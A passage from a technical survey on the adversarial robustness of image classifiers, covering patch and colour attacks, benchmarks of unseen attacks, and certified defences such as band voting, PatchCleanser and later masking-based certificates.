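| None | 25.0% | 80.7% | 19.4% |
| Training on noise | 42.5% | 48.3% | 28.9% |
| Randomised smoothing | 62.5% | 62.0% | 33.8% |
| Training on rectangles | 90.5% | 98.7% | 97.2% |

The sign test used only 40 stop signs, so each sign counts for 2.5 percentage points, but rectangle training's advantage is far larger than that. On faces, both small-norm defences made the network more vulnerable to the smaller patch.

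Networks trained on noise also did badly against the eyeglass frames. The best of them kept less than 40% accuracy under a strong attack and got more than 30% of faces wrong even without one. The defences did work against noise, the attack they were designed for. The networks trained in stages up to 16/255 kept 73.6% accuracy on faces and 86.8% on signs under noise of 8/255. Wu and colleagues therefore blame the poor results on the mismatch between noise and physical attacks.

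Training against rectangular patches also worked well against other shapes, including glasses, scattered stickers, triangles and a heart. It helped against somewhat larger patches too. On faces, accuracy stayed above 97% for patches 1.5 times as large as the training rectangles, then fell to 81.2% for patches covering 20% of the image and 24.2% for those covering 25%.

Training against rectangles did not protect face recognition networks from faint noise. Under noise of 2/255, the rectangle-trained networks kept 33% to 41% accuracy, compared with 44% for an ordinary network. The same training did help on road signs, where it raised accuracy under noise of 8/255 from 24.7% to between 39% and 47%. Wu and colleagues call the method largely unhelpful against noise, which fits the face results but understates the improvement on road signs.

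### A benchmark of unseen attacks

Researchers can also test a defence on attacks it was not trained against. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduces a benchmark for this, ImageNet-UA. Its six held-out attacks are L1 changes, warping, changes to the frequencies that a JPEG file stores, and optimised versions of fog, snow and Gabor noise (a striped texture).

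Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so raw accuracies would be difficult to average. The benchmark scores a network against each attack by comparing it with networks that trained on that attack:

score = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at six attack sizes) / (sum of the best accuracies from training on that attack)

For example, if a network's six accuracies add up to 250 and the specialists' add up to 400, the score is 62.5. Testing six attack sizes matters because a network can look robust against a weak version of an attack and fail against a stronger one.

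Kang and colleagues trained 48 networks, each against one attack at one budget. The table gives some of their results for ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes. The L2 budget of 9.4 is enough to change every colour value in an image by about 6/255.

| Trained against | Accuracy, no attack | Score against L∞ noise | Average score, six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
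| L∞, 4/255 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, 16/255 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| L∞, 32/255 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, 9.4 | 76.8% | 79.6 | 50.7 |

Training on faint L∞ noise tripled the average score on unseen attacks. Raising the budget from 4/255 to 16/255 made the network better against L∞ noise but worse against the unseen attacks, a drop that testing only on L∞ noise would miss. Lower accuracy on unaltered images does not explain the drop, because a network trained with a larger L2 budget scored 50.5 on the unseen attacks with only 68.3% accuracy on unaltered images.

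L2 training gave the best results among the single norms, possibly because an L2 attacker can spread a change thinly or concentrate it, so the network trains on more varied changes. L2 training improved the scores against snow, warping and Gabor noise, which look nothing like L2 noise, but not against fog. Even so, its average score of 50.7 means the network was only about half as accurate under attack as the specialists. Training on L∞ and L2 together doubled the computation and raised the best average only to 50.9.

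Some networks improved without training on any attacks. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of simple alterations, raised the average score of a ResNet-50 from 13.2 to 23.2 and did not lower its ordinary accuracy. Training a larger network on about a billion extra pictures raised its score from 13.4 to 19.0.

### Training on combined colour changes

Hsiung and colleagues trained networks on several changes applied one after another. Their attack can shift the hue anywhere on the colour wheel, multiply saturation and contrast by 0.7 to 1.3, change the brightness by up to 0.2 in either direction, rotate the picture by up to 10 degrees, and add L∞ noise. It uses PGD to choose the size of each change and also searches for the most damaging order.

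The order in which attacks are combined affects how often they succeed. On ImageNet, a hue change followed by noise fooled a network trained against noise on 72.3% of the pictures it had classified correctly, compared with 64.6% for the reverse order. When the noise comes last, the attacker can fit it to the new colours.

The defence starts with a network trained on noise and continues training it on the combined attack, because training from scratch was unstable. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-50 networks. "Five changes" means every change except noise.

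| Data and training | No attack | Hue only | Five changes | Noise only | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.2% | 81.8% | 44.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, noise | 87.0% | 70.8% | 21.3% | 49.2% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-10, combined | 82.1% | 80.6% | 66.6% | 41.9% | 21.8% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.1% | 50.9% | 20.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet, noise | 62.4% | 38.1% | 9.0% | 28.9% | 2.8% |
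| ImageNet, combined | 60.0% | 51.0% | 38.9% | 20.9% | 11.8% |

Training on noise made the networks less robust to hue changes and to the five changes together. Their lower accuracy before the attack explains only part of this. Among CIFAR-10 pictures that each network had classified correctly, the five changes fooled the ordinary network on 53.6% and the noise-trained network on 75.5%.

A difference in budget probably explains much of the apparent conflict between this result and Laidlaw and Feizi's finding that training on noise helps against recolouring. Their RGB attack could move a colour channel by at most 0.1, about three times the noise budget. A full hue shift can turn pure red into pure green, which moves two channels by 1.0, about 32 times the noise budget. Cancellation within colour groups could plausibly offset the smaller of these changes but is unlikely to offset the larger.

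The combined training clearly helps, but it lowers robustness to noise by about 7 points on CIFAR-10 and 8 on ImageNet. Much of the benefit does not require optimised colours. In a test on WideResNets, a noise-trained network had 8.1% accuracy under the five changes. Further noise training on randomly recoloured and rotated pictures raised this to 47.5%, and training on the combined attack gave about 67%.

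These accuracies may be too high, because the search for the worst hue looks weak. It fooled the ordinary CIFAR-10 network on 14.4% of the pictures the network had classified correctly, about as often as Hosseini and Poovendran fooled VGG16 with a single random hue. The networks differ, but a search over one number should do much better than a single guess. The combined training needs to be tested with a more thorough search before anyone relies on it against a patient attacker.

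Hsiung and colleagues also ranked ten leading CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench under noise and under the combined attack. The noise ranking agreed poorly with the combined-attack rankings, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.38, but the rankings from two versions of the combined attack agreed even less with each other, at 0.16. With ten closely matched models, small differences can reorder the list, so this is weak evidence that the benchmark ranks models wrongly.

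### One weakness or many

These results could mean that each restriction exposes a separate weakness, such as one in how the network handles colour, another in how it handles small regions, and a third in how it handles fine noise. They could also mean that all the attacks exploit a single weakness, such as a general oversensitivity to changes that people ignore, and that training blocks only the attacks it uses without removing the weakness.

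The strongest evidence that these weaknesses are separate comes from cases where training on one attack doesn't help against another, or makes the network more vulnerable to it. Noise training made the face network more vulnerable to small patches and the CIFAR-10 network more vulnerable to hue changes. It also left ImageNet networks just as dependent on backgrounds. More recently, *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that ResNet-50s trained on pictures with partly transparent geometric patterns over them became robust to new shapes and rotations of the patterns but not to new colours. The researchers conclude that networks learn to ignore shape changes and colour changes separately.

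However, when robustness to one attack does not carry over to another, that does not prove the two attacks exploit separate weaknesses. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) finds that robustness learned at one noise budget carries over poorly to other budgets. Training at a large budget lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures and under weak attacks, while training at a small budget fails against strong attacks. Yet noise of 4/255 and noise of 16/255, for example, presumably exploit the same weakness.

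Even the cases where training against one attack made a network more vulnerable to another are consistent with a single weakness. Faint noise can't turn a red object green, so a network trained against such noise can safely rely more on broad areas of colour, which would make it more vulnerable to a hue attack. None of these studies tested this explanation.

The best evidence for a shared weakness is that some changes to training help against many attacks at once. Training against L2 attacks helped against snow and warping, and AugMix helped without using any attacks. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* compares 36 models, from ResNet-50 to models with billions of parameters, on six kinds of altered picture, including random colour changes, geometric masks and artistic styles. A model ten times as large had an average attack success rate about 13 percentage points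 lower. Ten times as much training data lowered the rate by only about half a percentage point once the effect of model size was separated out.

These results on larger models are weaker evidence than they look, because an average can fall even if one kind of alteration stays as damaging as before, and because none of the alterations were optimised against the model. In a ten-class test with the strongest masks, even the best models still misclassified about 13% of the pictures that people classified correctly. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) trains networks on L∞ noise and tests them on other changes. It finds that, for networks trained from scratch, robustness to artificial corruptions is only weakly correlated with robustness to natural changes in pictures.

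The overlap between the two sets of allowed pictures predicts most of the results better than either interpretation does. Noise training covers many mild recolourings but few large hue shifts, and rectangle training covers most of what a sticker or a pair of glasses can do. Overlap does not explain why L2 training helps against snow, or why rectangle training helped road sign classifiers withstand noise, so different attacks probably exploit some of the same weaknesses in a network. To find out how much, researchers would need to repeat Laidlaw and Feizi's table on large current models, with several budgets for each attack and a strong search for adversarial images for every entry.

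## What can be proved when the attacker is restricted

An adversarially trained network's measured accuracy holds only against the attacks researchers have tried. But if the set T(x) of allowed pictures is narrow and exactly defined, a defender can sometimes prove that no picture in it changes the model's answer. Such a proof is called a certificate, and certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model classifies correctly with a certificate.

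### Filters that failed

Early defences against patches tried to clean up the picture before the network classified it. Patches typically contain sharp jumps between neighbouring pixels, so local gradient smoothing darkens each pixel according to how abruptly the picture changes there. Digital watermarking masks dense areas where small changes would strongly affect the loss.

Both defences worked well against attacks that did not account for them. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, also tried attacks that took the filter into account. The table gives the remaining accuracy on ImageNet.

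| Filter | Patch | Attack ignores the filter | Attack accounts for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local gradient smoothing | 42 × 42 | 78% | 14% |
| Local gradient smoothing | 60 × 60 | 71% | 3% |
| Digital watermarking | 42 × 42 | 56% | 13% |
| Digital watermarking | 60 × 60 | 45% | 5% |

The attack on local gradient smoothing computed the gradient through the smoothing step. The watermarking filter has no usable gradient, so the attack on it ran the filter as usual but calculated the gradient as if the filter had left the image unchanged. These attacks could only place patches in the corners, so an attacker who could choose any position would do at least as much damage.

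Chiang and colleagues introduced the first certificate against patches. For each patch position, the method lets every pixel inside the patch take any value from 0 to 1, keeps the other pixels fixed, and computes bounds on each unit's value, layer by layer. For example, a unit with weights of 0.5 and −0.5 on two patch pixels must have a value between −0.5 and 0.5. If the lowest possible logit for the true class is above the highest possible for every other class, no patch at that position can change the label. The method repeats this check for every position, or 784 times for a 5 by 5 patch on a CIFAR-10 image.

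The ranges are usually too wide, because the calculation doesn't account for many values inside the network rising and falling together. Even with special training, the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 30.3% for 5 by 5 patches, and accuracy without an attack fell to 47.8%. The method also required too much computation for ImageNet.

### Voting by narrow bands

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, found a certificate that requires no calculation inside the network. Their defence hides all but one vertical band of the picture, classifies what is left, repeats this for every position of the band, and chooses the class with the most votes. Bands that run off the right edge continue on the left, so a picture 224 pixels wide has 224 bands.

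Suppose the bands are s pixels wide and the patch is m pixels wide, starting at column i. A band touches the patch only if it starts somewhere from column i − s + 1 to column i + m − 1. There are m + s − 1 such columns, so the patch can affect at most that many votes. At worst, every one of those votes moves from the leading class to its closest rival, which shrinks the lead by two each time. The answer is therefore safe if

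lead > 2(m + s − 1)

With a patch 32 pixels wide and bands of 19 pixels, the patch touches at most 50 bands, so the method can certify a picture only if the leading class is ahead by more than 100 votes. If "dog" has 170 votes and "cat" has 40, an attacker can at most lower "dog" to 120 and raise "cat" to 90, and "dog" still wins. If the votes are 150 and 60, the attacker might change them to 100 and 110, so the method can't certify the picture.

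The formula doesn't depend on the patch's height, so the same certificate covers a stripe 32 pixels wide that runs the full height of the picture.

On ImageNet, Levine and Feizi reached 44.6% accuracy without an attack and 13.9% certified accuracy against patches of 42 by 42 pixels. Local gradient smoothing kept about the same accuracy, 14%, under one particular attack, but the certified figure is a lower bound for every possible patch attack of that size.

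Most of the later improvement came from a better classifier for the individual bands. *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers* (Salman, Jain and colleagues, 2021) replaced the convolutional network with a transformer, which was faster and more accurate on narrow bands because it can skip the hidden tiles. Widening the bands to 37 pixels also raised the largest model's ordinary accuracy from 69.3% to 73.2%. Certified accuracy barely changed, because the network makes fewer mistakes on wider bands, which offsets the patch touching more of them.

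### Two rounds of masking

A band 19 pixels wide shows the network only 8% of the picture. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) instead hides only a small part, so that any good classifier can still work on the rest. For a 32 by 32 patch on a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, its formula gives 36 square masks in a 6 by 6 grid. Each mask is 64 pixels wide, and neighbouring masks start at most 33 pixels apart.

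One of these masks always covers the whole patch. Along one row, the first mask covers pixels 0 to 63 and the next covers 33 to 96. A 32-pixel patch that extends past pixel 63 must start at pixel 33 or later, where the next mask begins. In general, masks that start s pixels apart must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide to cover every patch of width p.

The defender doesn't know which mask covers the patch, so PatchCleanser works as follows:

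1. Classify the picture under each mask in turn. If all the answers agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority, and add every mask in the set as a second mask. If the label stays the same every time, return it.
3. If no mask passes this test, return the majority label.

The certificate requires the network to classify the unaltered picture correctly under every pair of masks, including a mask paired with itself. If it does, no patch of the assumed size can make PatchCleanser return a wrong label, because at least one mask covers the whole patch, and under that mask the attacked picture is identical to the original.

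Step 1 can't return a wrong label, because the covering mask gives the right label, so the masks can't all agree on a wrong one. In step 2, a mask that gives a wrong label can't pass, because one of the second masks is the covering mask, which restores the right label. Step 3 can't return a wrong label either, because if the majority label were wrong, the covering mask's label would have differed from it, and that mask would have passed step 2 and ended the procedure.

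The table compares these defences on ImageNet for a patch covering 2% of the picture.

| Defence | Accuracy without an attack | Certified accuracy | Time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Band voting, 2020 version | 44.4% | 14.0% | 0.15 s |
| Band voting with a transformer | 69.3% | 38.3% | 0.03 s |
| The same, using every tenth band | 68.3% | 36.9% | 0.003 s |
| PatchCleanser, 36 masks | 83.9% | 62.1% | 0.67 s |
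| PatchCleanser, fewer masks | 82.7% | 44.3% | 0.08 s |

The times for band voting are averages over batches of 1,024 pictures, while those for PatchCleanser come from single pictures. When Xiang and colleagues ran the 2020 version of band voting on single pictures, it took 4.7 seconds per picture, about seven times as long as PatchCleanser.

PatchCleanser was the first of these defences to cost almost no ordinary accuracy. The transformer inside it scored 84.8% on its own.

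### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a certified accuracy of 75.5% for the same patch size and an ordinary accuracy of 84.5%. It uses one round of masks, arranged so that several, usually six, cover each possible patch. If the classifier's answers on the masked images disagree and one class has exactly six votes, CertMask returns that class. Otherwise it returns the majority class.

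The paper proves that enough masks cover every patch, but it doesn't prove that this voting rule then returns the right label. Suppose the classifier gives the right label under the six masks that cover the patch, and the attacker designs the patch so that it also gives the right label under one other mask. The right label then has seven votes, so the rule for six no longer applies and the defence returns the majority label, which the attacker controls. It is unclear whether anyone could build such a patch, but a certificate has to rule it out.

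The speed advantage is also doubtful. CertMask's computation grows in proportion to the number of masks, whereas PatchCleanser's can grow with the square of the number of masks, but CertMask needs many more masks. For a 2% patch and the 48-pixel masks used in the experiment, the paper's formula gives 1,176 masks, compared with 666 different mask pairs for PatchCleanser. Lyu and colleagues cite a best figure of 64.9% for PatchCleanser, from a version with improved training, which is a safer estimate of what defenders can currently prove.

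CertMask's 75.5% may measure detection, an easier goal in which the defence only has to raise an alarm. One round of masks is enough for detection. If the network classifies the original image correctly under each mask, any patch that produces a wrong label also makes the predictions disagree, because the mask that covers the patch restores the correct label. Xiang and colleagues measured 74.3% for an earlier detection method of this kind.

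Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, extend detection to pictures that the network gets wrong under some masks. Their method, HiCert, also raises an alarm if any masked answer has low confidence. This lets it certify a picture if every wrong answer under a single mask has low confidence. With a confidence threshold of 0.8, HiCert's certified accuracy on ImageNet was 82.0%, up from 69.3% for simple agreement and close to the network's full accuracy of 82.5%.

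HiCert raised false alarms on 48.6% of the unattacked pictures that the network classified correctly, compared with 16.0% for simple agreement. Only 42.4% of all pictures were correctly classified, certified and free of a false alarm under HiCert, compared with 69.3% under simple agreement, so simple agreement is more useful where alarms are disruptive. An attacker can also trigger alarms deliberately, which, as Xiang and colleagues point out, is a problem for a driverless car with nobody to take over.

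Certified accuracy is measured on test pictures that researchers know to be unaltered, but someone using the system has a new picture that may already contain a patch. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove that PatchCleanser's check, run with the network's own label in place of the true one, always fails on a successfully attacked version of a certified picture. It fails because the mask that covers the patch restores the original label, which differs from the label the attack produced.

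MRCert can certify some attacked pictures by using up to four masks at once. It looks for one mask after which the label stays the same under any three further masks. On pictures attacked with 32-pixel patches, it returned the right label with a certificate 24.8% of the time, while PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser, never did. The stricter test lowers certified accuracy on unaltered pictures to 39.5%, compared with 53.4% for PatchCURE. Certifying the ImageNet validation set of 50,000 pictures took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per picture.

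### Classifying with part of the picture hidden

PatchCleanser's certified accuracy is measured without running an attack, by checking whether the network classifies ordinary pictures correctly under every pair of masks. It therefore also measures how well the network classifies pictures with parts hidden.

Two masks of 64 by 64 pixels hide up to 16% of the picture. PatchCleanser was right on 83.9% of unaltered pictures, and its network was right under every pair of masks on 62.1%. At least one pair of masks therefore changed the network's answer on about a quarter of the pictures PatchCleanser got right. With masks large enough for a patch of 112 by 112 pixels, a pair can hide up to 65% of the picture, and the network was still right under every pair on 20.5% of pictures.

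These pictures contain enough evidence outside any one patch for the network to identify the object. Without a defence, such a network can still give the wrong label when a patch is present. This supports the earlier explanation that patches work through the way a network combines evidence, and not only by hiding the object.

A certificate can fail because the masks hide essential information or because the network was not trained on images with black squares. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports both causes on German road signs. With an ordinarily trained ResNet-50, PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of signs against a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. On a smaller network, a mask near the border caused an error rate of about 3%, while one over the centre caused 50% to 59%. PatchCleanser certified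 none of the 651 speed limit signs, because signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same once a mask hides the digits.

Saxena and colleagues then trained the networks on pictures covered by pairs of the defence's own masks, with extra masks near the centre. Certified accuracy rose to 60.0% for the ResNet-50, while its accuracy with the defence on unattacked signs fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. Much of the original failure was therefore due to training. They say the new training makes the network rely on cues away from the centre, but do not identify those cues. If some of the cues are specific to this set of photographs, the certificates are still valid for the test pictures, but certified accuracy could be much lower on other roads.

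Attacks can also fail often when certified accuracy is low. The ordinarily trained ResNet-50 with PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of signs but kept 74.6% accuracy under an actual patch attack. That attack used random positions and targeted the network without its defence, so a better attack would probably lower the accuracy. The true robustness is between 4.8% and 74.6%.

### Assumptions that break the proof

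Every patch certificate assumes a maximum patch size. If the real patch is larger, it may stick out from under every mask, and the proof no longer applies. A defender can allow for this by assuming a larger patch, but this lowers certified accuracy. PatchCleanser's fell from 62.1% to 46.1% when Xiang and colleagues doubled the patch's width to 64 pixels.

The sticker's shape matters too, because a long thin sticker may not fit under a square mask that covers a square sticker of the same area. Six mask shapes can cover every rectangle with up to 1% of the picture's area, but using them reduced certified accuracy from 68.2% to 49.8% on a sample of 500 pictures.

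With two patches, a single mask may cover only one of them, so the defence has to use masks in pairs, and a certificate requires the right label under every set of four masks. Certified accuracy was 45.8% for two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% for one patch of 2%. Zhou and colleagues found that PatchCURE could not certify any pictures against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels or larger.

The proof also fails if anything outside the patch changes, because the attacked picture then differs from the original even when the mask covers the patch. A real sticker can cast a shadow or blur into the pixels around it. Khanal and colleagues raise a similar objection for medical images, where unwanted marks may be irregular, overlap, or appear in several places. An attacker can also add faint noise to the whole picture. When Levine and Feizi tested such noise on CIFAR-10, their defended model was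 somewhat less accurate than an undefended one.

### Certificates for colour shifts

Masks don't protect against a colour shift because it changes the whole picture. But a shift in hue, saturation or brightness can be described by a single number, so a defender can check its entire range.

Proving that a picture is safe from brightness shifts needs its own method. In the six-pixel linear model from earlier, an attacker could change the label by changing each pixel separately, but not by changing them all by the same amount. A verifier (a program that searches for certificates) built for L∞ noise has to allow for separate changes, so it can't prove that the picture is safe from a brightness shift.

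*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (2019) introduces Semantify-NN, which lets existing verifiers for norm attacks handle changes such as a hue shift. It adds layers in front of the network that take the size of the change as input and output the altered image. The verifier can then treat that size as the input and limit that one number. The method covers hue, saturation, lightness, brightness, contrast and rotation, and includes a refinement step that strengthens the certificates.

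Splitting the range into smaller pieces also makes the bounds tighter. Suppose that brightening a picture by t gives "cat" a logit of 1.15 + t and "dog" a logit of 1 + t, where t can be anything from 0 to 0.2. "Cat" always wins, but a verifier that bounds the two logits separately gets a minimum of 1.15 for "cat" and a maximum of 1.20 for "dog", so it can't prove this. If it splits the range in half, "cat" is at least 1.15 and "dog" at most 1.10 in the lower half, and the same bounds are 1.25 and 1.20 in the upper half. This proves that "cat" wins over the whole range.

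Bounds that cover every hue in a range are stronger evidence of robustness than Hosseini and Poovendran's random search, which can miss a harmful hue between two that it tried.

Splitting is not enough if the verifier ignores that the pixels change together. Shifting the hue by a hundredth of the colour wheel can change one channel of a vivid pixel by 0.06, or 0.03 either side of the midpoint. A verifier that lets every pixel vary separately by that much has to prove robustness to noise of about 8/255, a level that reduced Laidlaw and Feizi's ordinary networks to zero accuracy. Verifiers can account for the link between pixels by expressing their bounds as functions of the shift.

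Current verifiers for norm attacks use the same combination of bounds and splitting. One example is α,β-CROWN, which *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) applies to three datasets of small images, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet.

The number of pieces to check grows very quickly with the number of values the attacker can adjust. Dividing one shift into 100 pieces takes 100 checks, but dividing each of three shifts into 100 pieces takes a million. The colour curves in Zhao and colleagues' attack have 192 adjustable numbers, and halving the range of each would give about 6 × 10⁵⁷ combinations. A verifier would therefore need tight bounds over wide ranges to certify a picture against such an attack.

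Even if a picture has separate certificates for two kinds of change, such as brightness shifts and faint noise, neither covers the additional pictures an attacker can make by combining the changes.
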